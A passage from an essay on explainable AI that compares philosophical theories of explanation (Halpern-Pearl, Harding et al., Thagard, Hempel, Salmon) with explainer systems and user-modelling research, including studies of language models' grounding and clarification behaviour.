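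They represent what a person knows by K, which here means the set of situations that the person thinks possible. (Van Fraassen's K was a body of accepted theories and facts.) A fact explains the fire relative to K if it meets these conditions:

- **EX1.** There is a fire in every situation in K.
- **EX2.** In every situation in K where the proposed explanation is true, it is a sufficient cause of the fire.
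- **EX3.** The explanation is minimal, so no part of it would satisfy EX2 alone.
- **EX4.** The explanation is false in at least one situation in K and true in at least one other.

Under EX2, the basic test of a cause is whether the fire would have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl allow some other facts to change during this test. If the spark and the leaked chemical were each enough to start the fire, removing only the spark would make no difference. Removing it would have made a difference if the chemical had not leaked, so the spark still counts as a cause. EX3 removes irrelevant details from a sufficient cause, such as the sneeze in "an arsonist dropped a match and sneezed."

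Five situations are compatible with the fire:

| Situation | Spark | Oxygen | Chemical leak | In the visitor's K | In the operator's K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | no |

The visitor takes oxygen for granted, so she considers situations 1, 2 and 3 possible. The spark is present in situations 1 and 2 and causes the fire in both. It is absent in situation 3, so she didn't already know there was a spark. The spark meets all four conditions. Oxygen fails EX4 because it is present in every situation she considers.

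The operator knows about the spark, so he considers situations 1, 2 and 4 possible. For him, oxygen meets all four conditions and the spark fails EX4. The two listeners have the same causal model and differ only in K.

Someone who knew neither fact would consider all five situations possible. The spark alone would then fail EX2, because in situation 4 there was a spark but no oxygen, and the chemical caused the fire. The full explanation would be "a spark and oxygen". Halpern and Pearl call the spark alone a partial explanation and measure how good it is by the probability that it caused the fire, given that it occurred. In their example, "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" partially explains her tan. If the chance that it was sunny there is 0.9, the explanation has a goodness of 0.9.

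The barometer is no longer a problem, because it does not cause the storm in any situation. But a designer should notice that the definition does not require an explanation to be true. The chemical leak also meets all four conditions for the visitor, although no chemical leaked. Halpern and Pearl define what *would* explain the fire if it were true, and they note that a truth requirement is easy to add.

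They also let an explanation include part of the causal model. For example, if a man who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing gets lung cancer, someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear how the fibres cause cancer, while someone who knows about asbestos but not his job needs to hear where he worked. The loan applicant also lacks a causal rule if she knows that she has three loans but not that the classifier counts them. Model reconciliation supplies missing rules like these, among other things.

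### Why speakers prefer to mention unknown causes

Halpern and Pearl exclude known facts by stipulating a condition, EX4. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, derive the preference for unknown causes from a more basic assumption, that the speaker wants to be useful. They build on mathematical models of conversation that formalise Grice's ideas about cooperation.

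In their account, "because" always introduces a cause. The speaker imagines how a listener who takes her words literally would change his beliefs and then act. She weighs how well each answer would lead him to act against the effort of saying and understanding it, and chooses the best one. A more sophisticated listener can also consider why she chose that answer over others.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. A neighbor asks his friend why. He knows that the house was thatched and that there had been no rain, but not which of these causes fires. He thinks it equally likely that only thatch matters, that only drought matters, that a fire takes both, and that either is enough. In fact a fire takes both, but suppose his friend can mention only one.

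The man may be deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof or whether to move somewhere wetter. His friend thinks he is equally likely to be facing either decision. Replacing the roof and moving are each worth 0 whatever causes fires. Keeping the roof is worth −1 if thatch causes fires and +1 if it doesn't, and staying is worth −1 if drought causes fires and +1 if it doesn't.

Now suppose he already knows that drought is a cause. This leaves three possibilities: only drought matters, both drought and thatch are needed, or either is enough. Keeping the roof has a pay-off of +1 in the first case and −1 in the other two, an average of −1/3. If his friend says "because of the drought", he learns nothing and the average stays the same. If she says "because of the thatch", he can rule out the first case, and the expected pay-off of keeping the roof falls to −1.

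Harding and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. One setting of their model gives

P(replace the roof) = 1 / (1 + e^x)

where x is the expected pay-off of keeping it. This is 0.58 when x is −1/3 and 0.73 when x is −1. The same formula gives the chance that he moves. The last column shows how well he does on average over the two decisions, given that a fire really takes both causes.

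| What he knows beforehand | Cause his friend mentions | Chance he replaces the roof | Chance he moves | Average pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | Thatch | 0.73 | 0.58 | −0.34 |
| Neither cause | Drought | 0.58 | 0.73 | −0.34 |
| Drought is a cause | Thatch | 0.73 | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| Drought is a cause | Drought | 0.58 | 0.73 | −0.34 |

If the listener knows about neither the drought nor the thatch, mentioning either cause is equally useful. Once he knows about the drought, mentioning the thatch is more useful, and this doesn't require a separate rule against repeating what he knows.

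The advantage is small, though, and in these figures it exists only because he sometimes chooses badly. A literal-minded listener who always took the better bet would replace his roof and move in all four rows, so what his friend said would make no difference.

The account also predicts exceptions to the preference. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, but he wonders whether Charlie is also upset about a birthday Bob forgot. He asks their friend Alice, who has time to name only one cause. If she says "because you were late", she tells him something he already knew, but he can infer that the birthday isn't the problem, since otherwise she would have mentioned it. He can then apologise for the right thing. EX4 would exclude her answer. I think this is the best argument for deriving the preference instead of imposing it, though the example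 is contrived, as Harding and colleagues admit.

### Thagard on which explanation to believe

People often have to choose between competing explanations. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in *Explanatory Coherence* (1989) that they should accept the hypothesis that fits best with everything else they believe. Thagard uses "coherence" to mean how well a set of propositions fits together, whereas Sokol and Flach use it to mean how well an explanation fits the user's mental model.

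For Thagard, two propositions cohere if one explains the other or if they explain something together. They conflict if they contradict each other. Observations get some credibility of their own, and a hypothesis loses support if it needs many extra assumptions to explain anything. Thagard wrote a program, ECHO, that passes support back and forth between propositions until the levels of support stop changing. He and Karsten Verbeurgt later described a version simple enough to work by hand. It scores each way of dividing the propositions into accepted and rejected, and the score is higher when coherent propositions are on the same side and conflicting ones are on opposite sides.

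Suppose the loan applicant knows two facts:

- The bank refused her.
- The bank approved her sister, who earns the same but has no other loans.

She considers two hypotheses, that the bank looks only at debts and that it looks only at income. The debt hypothesis explains both facts, while the income hypothesis explains only her own refusal. Suppose she accepts both facts. Suppose also that each explanatory link is worth 1 point and the contradiction between the hypotheses is worth 2.

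If she accepts the debt hypothesis and rejects the income hypothesis, she satisfies two explanatory links and the contradiction, for a score of 4. Accepting only the income hypothesis scores 3. Accepting both also scores 3, because she satisfies all the links but not the contradiction. Rejecting both scores 0. She should therefore believe debt was the reason.

If she had never heard about her sister's loan, each hypothesis would explain one fact and score 3. Even if the bank gave her the true explanation, she would have no more reason to believe it than the false one.

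Thagard's theory shows that a listener's other beliefs matter even when the speaker says something true and new. It can't settle whether explanation is relative to a listener, because before the program that implements it can run, someone has to specify which propositions explain which.

### Hempel and Salmon on the other side

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought of an explanation as an argument. Its premises are laws of nature and particular conditions, and its conclusion is the fact being explained. Hempel developed this proposal with Paul Oppenheim in the 1940s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes how it shaped the later debate.

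Van Fraassen gives an example that suits Hempel's view well. Someone puts two kilograms of copper at 60°C into three kilograms of water at 20°C, and both reach 22.5°C. Why that temperature? The specific heats of copper and water are 0.1 and 1, and the heat that the copper loses must equal the heat that the water gains:

0.1 × 2 × (60 − T) = 1 × 3 × (T − 20)

The only solution is T = 22.5. This derivation is equally valid for a chemist who knows the specific heats and for a child who has never heard of them. The child may need a longer lesson, but on Hempel's view she would learn the same explanation.

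Hempel said that an explanation should give good grounds for expecting the fact, by which he meant a logical relation between statements. Although this can sound like Gärdenfors's view, Hempel wasn't describing a change in someone's mind. He agreed that statistical explanations depend on a body of accepted statements, but he had in mind the science of the time rather than what one listener knew.

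Wesley Salmon rejected the view that explanations are arguments, which he attributes to Hempel in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (Salmon, 1989). His best-known counterexample is a man who takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Every man who takes these pills avoids pregnancy, so the argument is sound, but the pills make no difference. Salmon first tried to solve this problem with statistical relevance and later with causes. In his later view, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the world's causal network, which doesn't depend on who asks.

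The example of the pills is also a problem for Gärdenfors's account. Hearing about the pills would make it less surprising that the man didn't become pregnant to a listener who didn't know that men can't, but the pills still wouldn't explain it.

Another argument for Hempel and Salmon concerns what happens after someone learns a cause. If the operator hears about the oxygen at noon and rules out a chemical leak, his K shrinks to a single situation and nothing can satisfy EX4. Halpern and Pearl conclude that there is then no explanation relative to what he knows. Páez, objecting to a similar condition of Gärdenfors's, argues that it is more accurate to say this person already *has* the explanation. This seems right as a description of how people talk, though Halpern and Pearl can reply that the oxygen was an explanation relative to what the operator knew in the morning.

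We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and we can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle. Hempel's criterion can't distinguish the two calculations, although only the first explains anything. Causal theorists reply that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Van Fraassen says that which calculation explains something depends on the context, and he tells a story about a man who builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace at sunset. The story is less convincing than it first appears, because the man's wish for the shadow explains the tower's height, and he had that wish before he built the tower.

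The strongest argument for listener-relative theories is that an event has too many causes to list, so every explainer has to select. The factory fire also depended on the person who installed the door seal, the company that sold the grinder and the shape of the room. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Harding and colleagues quote, compares studying how scientists communicate to studying atmospheric distortion, which astronomers do only to see the stars more clearly. Harding and colleagues reply that one explanation is better than another because of the causes it selects. On their account, as on Halpern and Pearl's, causes are still facts about the world, so much of the remaining dispute is over whether to call the selection part of explaining or part of communicating the explanation.

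### What this means for a designer

A designer who agrees with Hempel and Salmon would start an explainer by finding out what produced the output. The designer could check that account against the system without involving a user. A record of what users know would then affect only the explanation's wording and length. On this view, if the applicant can't make sense of her twenty-bar chart, the bank has explained its decision but communicated it badly.

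Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that accounts of explanation as an eternal relation between two things are inadequate for automated decisions, because the people involved in a decision need it to be explainable to them.

A designer who follows van Fraassen has to find out which contrast the user has in mind. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, why it refused her but approved her sister, or why it refused her now when it lent to her two years ago. The answers might be, respectively, that she has three loans, that her sister has none, and that she has taken out another loan since. A system that always answers the first question will sometimes give a true reply that doesn't answer the user's question.

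Under Halpern and Pearl's conditions, the system needs a record of which situations the user considers possible, so that it can leave out what she already knows. If that leaves nothing to explain, she may be asking about the rule rather than the facts, as in the asbestos worker example. Under Harding and colleagues' model, the system would also need to know what she is trying to decide. If she plans to reapply, she needs to know what she can change, but if she is considering a complaint, she needs to know whether the bank used something it shouldn't have. Their model assumes that the speaker wants only to help the listener, which may not be true of a bank facing a complaint.

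A designer can do most of this without settling the philosophical dispute, by having the system first identify the real causes and then choose among them for a particular user. The false explanation about "employment stability" would pass Gärdenfors's test because it would make the refusal less surprising to the applicant. A system that started from the classifier's actual causes would not produce it.

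## What goes wrong when a machine explains without knowing its listener?

A program can report exactly what produced its output and still not help the listener understand it. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on treating serious bacterial infections by applying rules collected from specialists. When MYCIN asked for a piece of information, a doctor could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) says that the explainable systems of the 1970s and 1980s were largely designed to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words.

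MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A medical student who asked why could only be shown the rule again, because the program contained nothing else on the subject. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for students, explained in a 1983 paper that tetracycline builds up in growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth. The specialists behind the rule knew this, but nobody entered it because the program could give correct advice without it. An experienced doctor would fill in the reason from memory, but a student could only memorise the rule and wouldn't know that a doctor might reasonably break it to save a child's life.

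William Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could translate its own code into English, so it could report that it had lowered a dose because the patient's calcium was high. It couldn't explain that its programmers had included that step because high calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, generated the advice program from a store of medical facts and principles and recorded how it had used them, so it could give the reasons when a user asked.

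Even with a perfect model of what a student knew, MYCIN couldn't have explained the tetracycline rule, because the specialists' reason for the rule wasn't in the program.

### Patches of colour

A system can also give the right information in units that mean nothing to the user. To explain an image classifier, LIME cuts the photograph into segments, blanks out different combinations of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a linear model that gives each segment a weight, and shows the user the segments with the largest weights.

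The software that cuts the photograph into segments looks for edges between patches of colour. Sokol and Flach point out that these segments often don't match the parts a person would name, such as a dog's ears or tail. One segment might contain half a brown ear and a strip of the brown sofa behind it. If that segment gets the largest weight, the user can't tell whether the classifier responded to the dog or the sofa.

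Sokol and Flach propose letting users merge and split segments before LIME calculates the weights. Someone who wants to know about ears could draw a segment around each ear. Text poses the same problem because such methods usually treat it as a bag of separate words. "Not" and "good" then get separate weights, although readers take "not good" as one unit.

### Losing the thread

People leave a lot unsaid when they ask a follow-up question. Suppose the loan applicant asks Glass-Box, a system by Sokol and Flach that explains credit decisions, why she was refused. It answers that she would have been approved if she had two existing loans instead of three. She then asks, "What if I earned $200 less?"

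She probably means "if I had two loans and earned $200 less", because she has started planning to pay one off. But she could be asking about her application as it stands, and Glass-Box can apply a "what if" question to either version. If it uses the original application, it will answer that the bank would refuse her. She may conclude that paying off the loan is pointless if her hours get cut, which could be false, and nothing in the exchange would reveal the mistake.

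Sokol and Flach describe the general problem as a drift between the explainer's internal state and the user's mental model. They recommend that the system state the context whenever it changes. But Glass-Box repeated users' conditions back to them so thoroughly that some answers became a long "monologue". Users also tended to apply an explanation of one case to similar ones. For example, the applicant might tell a friend with three loans to pay one off, although the explanation covered only the applicant's own case.

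### Expecting the machine to think like a person

When an explanation leaves something out, users fill the gap with whatever seems natural to them. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to machines and so expect machines to explain themselves in the terms people use to explain human behaviour.

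Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned a version of this idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. They showed people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels, one correct and one wrong, an image classifier had given each photograph. The classifier had been right on 30 and wrong on 59. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs. Another 46 also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier.

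Without the maps, people guessed that the classifier had chosen the correct label 73% of the time, when it had really done so for about a third of the photographs. Yang and colleagues think people expected the classifier to see what they saw. Their theory is that someone who then looks at a map compares it with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each label. The closer the match, the more they believe the classifier chose that label:

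P(label, given the map) ∝ P(label) × e^(−λ(1 − similarity))

Here P(label) is what people believe without a map, which the researchers took from the first group. The similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the map matches outlines that other participants drew around the regions they thought important for each label. The researchers fitted only λ, which sets how quickly belief falls as the match gets worse.

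For one photograph, the choices were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose people start 70% confident in "toaster", the map has a similarity of 0.2 to the toaster drawings and 0.8 to the quill drawings, and λ is 3. "Toaster" then scores 0.7 × e^(−2.4), or 0.064, and "quill" scores 0.3 × e^(−0.6), or 0.165, so belief in "quill" rises from 30% to 72%.

The maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, and made them slightly worse when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the classifier less well with the map than without it. The model's predictions matched these differences closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers, although the researchers hadn't planned that test in advance. In the tests they had planned, the model beat a version that ignored the maps.

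The 73% figure is weaker evidence for projection than it looks. On easy photographs, someone who thinks "it sees what I see" and someone who thinks "these systems are usually accurate" will give the same answer. The drawings are also flawed because, for the wrong labels, people were told to mark what they believed "the robot" had attended to, so those drawings are partly guesses about the machine. Still, the result should worry anyone who judges explanations by how sensible they look. On this theory, users who see a map that resembles their own reasons for the correct label will believe the classifier chose that label, whether or not it did.

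### What users read into common explanations

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, asked what people are likely to add to particular kinds of explanation. Folk concepts of behaviour are the everyday categories people use to make sense of what others do. The paper's example is a self-driving car that reads a 20 km/h sign as 50 because debris is covering its camera. The car speeds, hits a bump nobody could have seen, and crashes into a wall.

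A person who hears this story can distinguish how the car read the sign (its internal representation) from why it read the sign that way (the debris). They can also see that the bump contributed to the crash without affecting how the car read the sign, and they can imagine a contrasting case in which the camera was clean. Jacovi and colleagues argue that common explanation methods each supply some of this information and leave users to guess the rest.

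| What the user sees | What the user may wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| The classifier labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation is a training photograph of a tiger | The classifier looks for stripes, when it is using some other similarity |
| The classifier rates "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican" | Naming another country's food would change the result, when only naming another type of food would |
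| The explanation reports that the classifier detected the concept "whiskers" in a photograph of a cat | The cat's whiskers triggered it, when blades of grass did |
| The system writes "because it has whiskers" | The same as above |

The applicant could make the same kind of mistake with her bar chart. If the bar for her new job is long, she may assume that the bank thinks she is unreliable, when the classifier may only have learned that people with short job histories are often young.

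Jacovi and colleagues developed these cases by reasoning about an imagined user, so the cases show which mistakes are possible but not how often people make them. They do cite an experiment by Upol Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students and lay people read human-like thinking into AI explanations, and did so more strongly when the explanations were in ordinary language.

They also set a demanding test for an explanation, which is whether the user's resulting picture of the system survives further observations of its behaviour. They call this coherence, but it is different from fitting what the user already believed. The story about stripes fits most people's ideas about tigers well, but it would fail as soon as the classifier labelled a lion.

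### Searching for something both sides know

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that these problems can arise even when the system and the user have enough knowledge in common, because the explainer still has to find that shared knowledge.

In one example, an engineer has to explain a random forest to a doctor. A random forest is a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and the doctor would immediately understand a comparison to getting second opinions. But the engineer may start with the mathematics and not think of the comparison before the consultation ends.

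Truong and colleagues represent each person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. The explainer tries concepts from their own network one at a time until they find one that the listener also has, and then builds a path from it to the thing they want to explain. If the explainer's network has N concepts, all linked to each other, and k of them are shared, the average number of attempts is

N / (k + 1)

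With 300 concepts, this is 100 attempts if 2 are shared, 30 if 9 are shared and 10 if 29 are shared, so each extra shared concept saves the most attempts when few are shared to begin with.

Neither side knows k, however, and each failed attempt makes a small k more likely. Suppose 100 concepts remain to try, and the listener thinks it equally likely that they share 2 of them or 38. The first attempt has a 20% chance of working. Each failure makes 2 more likely, so the chance that the next attempt works falls to 16% after one failure, 12% after two and 9% after three. If the listener should keep trying only while that chance is at least 10%, they should give up after the third failure. But even if the two share 38 concepts, the first three attempts will all fail 23% of the time. In those cases the listener has good reason to stop, although 38 of the 97 untried concepts would work.

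People who are confident that they have a fair amount in common will keep trying longer, because a few failures don't change their minds. The model also implies that an explainer who knows more has a harder search, given the same amount of shared knowledge. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust AI systems because explanation isn't feasible.

They present their fully connected network as the easiest case for the explainer, since real knowledge is patchier, and they assume that listeners accept any path, however long. But their explainer also picks concepts with no information about the listener, which makes the search much harder than necessary. The New Yorkers in the postcard experiment worked out within a few cards what their partners knew. If a rough guess about the listener narrows the search to 20 concepts, 10 of them shared, the average falls to about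 two attempts. So the model is better evidence that knowing the listener helps than that trust is inevitable.

### Have fluent language models solved this?

Unlike MYCIN, a chatbot can explain the same thing to a ten-year-old or an actuary if the user asks. Its explanations also resemble those people give. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) examined GPT-4's responses to 200 requests and found explanations in 137 of the responses. Most of these explanations included illustrative elements such as examples, and more than half listed contributing factors.

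People leave out what they expect their listeners to know. "Bert is wearing shorts because he is in Malta", one of Kunz and Kuhlmann's examples, explains the shorts only to people who know that Malta is warm. A model that has learned to write this way will also leave things out, whether or not the reader knows them. Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't measure how often this happens, because in a preliminary study their raters could not agree on which explanations relied on common sense.

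People deal with this uncertainty by checking with the listener. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations and had GPT-3.5 write the turns of the teacher, emotional supporter or persuader. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a plain acknowledgment. In the emotional support and persuasion conversations, it never asked for clarification. Training on human preferences, which is meant to make models more helpful, reduced this checking in a model they tested. When prompted to check more, GPT-3.5 overshot, asking follow-up questions in 42% of emotional support turns, compared with 28% for the human supporters.

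*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs from two chatbot services with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Chatbot users asked for clarification three times as often as the chatbots did (6% of turns against 2%) and asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Extra material takes time to read, and Mueller and colleagues note that explaining something a person already understands can also make them doubt that they understood it.

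The clarification figure can mislead because it compares chatbots with their users. Human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The difference was larger for corrections, which users made in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with human assistants, although the tasks were different. Problems also tended to continue. On one service, the chance that a user's message would correct or rephrase something rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had done so.

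Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening requests. Some were clear, and others, such as "I need to remove a heart", called for a question. Models took the right approach 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the clear requests but asked a question in only 2% of the cases that required one. Some of the test's requirements are debatable. For example, it counts a question as the right reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would rather have a list of causes. The test also covered only early models, up to o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some newer products ask questions before they start work.

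### Using what both sides know

Asking questions is useful only if the model uses the answers. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a task similar to the tangram task. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on a series of four puzzles. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to build it from a set of 24. The same pieces came up in every puzzle, so pairs could settle on names for them.

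Pairs did better when the partner giving instructions could see the work in progress, but they didn't get more accurate from one puzzle to the next and developed little shared vocabulary. GPT-4.1 kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. People adapted to the model by adopting its identification numbers for the pieces. One person told it to turn a striped piece 90 degrees and had to tell it again in the next puzzle. When another asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next instruction.

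Poelitz and colleagues stress that their results apply to GPT-4.1 and that other models or prompts may give different results. They also took their human comparison from earlier experiments instead of running human pairs on the same puzzles.

Even if a model replies "got it", it may not be able to use the information later. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about recorded conversations, each identifying something by what was said earlier, such as the colour of the sofa in the room with the television. People answered 87.5% correctly in a validation study. Of five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the best reached 58% on its best category with the whole conversation available. Replacing the conversation with a summary, as chatbots often do to save space, usually made a smaller model's answers worse. The researchers did not test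 the largest commercial models on these questions.

Stronger models can use common ground if someone points it out. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, had models play a game in which one player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some of the other players, but not all, identify it. Most models gave clues that everyone understood. The researchers then gave two players the same set of stories and told them they shared it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues. Gemini hinted at a picture of a turkey by referring to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories.

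In another version, Gemini and GPT-5 had the same stories but nobody told them so. GPT-5 used the stories in 20% of its clues, down from 93%. Gemini still used them in 83% and scored no worse, but its written reasoning showed awareness of the shared stories only 5% of the time. It seems to have used the stories just because it had them. Ann and Bob were in a similar position when they had both read the corrected cinema listing but didn't know that they both had. A chatbot talking to a stranger is worse off, because nobody has given it a list of what it and the stranger share.

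### Has anyone measured the "unnatural" feeling?

Sokol and Flach observe that missing shared knowledge makes exchanges with machines feel unnatural and frustrating, but they didn't test this. They showed Glass-Box to 6 AI specialists at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival, and collected informal comments. Some people called it "unnatural" because of its synthetic voice. A more relevant complaint was that they couldn't argue with the explainer or convince it that a decision was wrong.

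The language model studies measured what people did. On one chatbot service, about 11% of sessions by users with more than one session began with the user repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. Many of those users were probably frustrated, but the logs don't record how they felt. A wrong answer could also have made them try again, even if the chatbot had understood them.

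## How can a machine find out what its user knows and believes?

A bank can fit an explanation to the loan applicant's beliefs only if it has some idea of what they are. It could guess them from what it knows about people like her, ask her, or infer them from what she says during the explanation. It could also let her choose what to hear, which would reduce how much it needs to know about her. If the explainer is a language model, its internal workings may already contain an estimate of her.

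### What a user model could contain

The simplest user model is a single score for expertise, but human explainers keep track of more than that. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, had nine students explain the board game Quarto to a listener without having the game in front of them. The researchers interviewed the explainers before they met their listeners. After the explanation, they played back moments from a video of it and asked the explainers what the listener had known or needed at that point.

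Before the meeting, the explainers assumed that the listener knew, for example, that board games have pieces and that players take turns. They often based these guesses on their own knowledge, and grew more confident in them once the listener started asking questions. The explainers also had some idea of what the listener didn't know yet, such as what the board looked like, and what the listener wanted to know.

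Schaffer and colleagues distinguish how a thing is built (for Quarto, the pieces and rules) from what it is for and why its parts matter (the strategies, or the point of a rule). Explainers were bad at anticipating listeners' interest in the second kind of information. In their comments on the middle of the explanation, they mentioned this interest 18 times because the listener had expressed it and only 5 times because they had assumed it. Several said explaining took so much attention that they couldn't always follow what the listener needed. Some stopped explaining while they believed the listener still had gaps, partly because nobody can learn to play well from a description alone.

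Nine students and one simple game are a narrow basis for designing software. The interviewers also asked specifically about knowledge and interests, so the study can't show that explainers track nothing else. But it suggests that a user model should record at least the user's knowledge and interests. The bank's user model might record that the applicant knows what a loan is, doesn't know that the classifier counts loans, and wants to know whether to reapply. It must also be able to record false beliefs, such as "banks refuse anyone who has just changed jobs", which a checklist of facts she knows or doesn't know would leave out.

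### Profiles set in advance

Designers in the 1980s usually described the user before the explanation began. Jerold Wallis and Edward Shortliffe, who worked on medical expert systems at Stanford, gave each concept and causal rule in an experimental program a complexity score and each user an expertise score. When the program explained a conclusion through a chain of causes, it left out the links that were too simple or too difficult for the user, so a doctor and a patient could get different parts of the same chain.

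Cécile Paris compared encyclopedias and found that those for adults tended to describe a device by listing its parts, while those for children tended to describe how it worked, step by step. Her program TAILOR could describe a device such as a telephone in either style. It listed the parts for experts, who could work out the process for themselves, and described the process for novices. Paris didn't want to sort everyone into two groups, so TAILOR's user model listed the particular objects and basic concepts that a user knew. The program could then change style partway through a description when it reached a part the user didn't know.

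TAILOR's list describes a user better than a single score, which can't show that an accountant knows all about credit but nothing about classifiers. The easiest way to fill in the list is to guess from the groups a person belongs to. People do this too, as when one New Yorker assumes that another knows the landmarks. It is riskier for a bank, which will talk down to some customers and confuse others if it infers how much they know about money from their age or postcode. If the profile is fixed, customers also can't correct it.

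### Asking and testing

Psychologists and designers have many ways of drawing out a person's mental model. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods that researchers use with AI systems into four families. The examples in this table show how each might work with the loan applicant.

| Family of methods | What the bank could ask the applicant to do |
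|---|---|
| Interviews and open questions | Say how she thinks the bank reached its decision |
| Thinking aloud and teaching back | Explain the refusal in her own words, as if to her sister |
| Comprehension scales and prediction tests | Predict the decision for someone with her income and no loans |
| Drawing and card sorting | Put cards naming the classifier's inputs in order of importance |

Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and colleagues have collected similar methods for testing explainable systems. One is to show people an explanation that contains errors and see whether they find them. Another is to offer several descriptions of the system and ask which is closest to what they believe.

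These methods can give different results for the same person. The applicant might predict the classifier's decisions fairly well and still describe it as a careful loan officer who weighs up her whole life. Sanchez and colleagues point out that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, finds that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on theory. It also finds that people understand AI systems through analogies and by treating them as human. A test that covers only the system's behaviour and inner workings would miss the applicant's view of the classifier as a loan officer.

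Asking people how well they understand something is quick but unreliable. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, after trying to explain how the devices worked.

Prediction questions are better at exposing a specific mistake. For example, Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, a file programmers use to keep other files out of their shared code. The user may therefore let the agent send sensitive data to an outside company. A single question, "Can the agent read this file?", would reveal the mistake.

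A question can show which mistake a user is making only if the possible mistakes lead to different answers. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton wrote a program called BUGGY, which treated children's subtraction errors as the result of correctly following a faulty procedure. Suppose a child writes that 52 − 27 is 35. The child may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column (7 − 2 and 5 − 2), or borrowing ten for the units but forgetting to take it off the tens (12 − 7 and 5 − 2). Both procedures give 35, so a teacher can't tell from this answer which one to correct. The teacher could find out by setting 53 − 27, for which the first procedure gives 34 and the second gives 36.

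A bank can't put its customers through many such tests. Researchers can pay people to sort cards for an hour, but an applicant who has just been refused a loan wants to know why. Sokol and Flach first had people enter 13 details about a made-up loan applicant by voice, but this was so slow that they switched to ten ready-made applicants.

People also reveal some of their beliefs without being asked. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compares the instructions that people wrote for human colleagues with those they wrote for AI. People gave colleagues open-ended instructions that left them room to decide, but gave the AI rigid, detailed ones. The instructions and accompanying interviews showed what people believed about an AI's reasoning, agency, knowledge and capacity. A system could infer some of these beliefs from the instructions it receives. It would have to allow for people writing differently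 to machines, since a user who spells out every step may know the subject well.

### Drawing conclusions from the conversation

A system can also begin with a rough estimate and revise it as the user responds. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a program that does this while explaining the board game Quarto. The program, which extends an earlier system called SNAPE, estimates how well the user has understood each fact about the game. It also estimates the user's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to cooperate.

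The user can click a smiley to signal that something was clear or unclear, or type a question. The program raises its estimate of the user's expertise when positive signals are frequent, and its estimate of attentiveness when feedback of either kind is frequent. It treats typed questions as a sign of cooperation. If the user types more slowly and deletes more than usual, the program raises its estimate of mental load and presents less at once. At a load of 0.6, it can give one fact of medium complexity or two simple ones.

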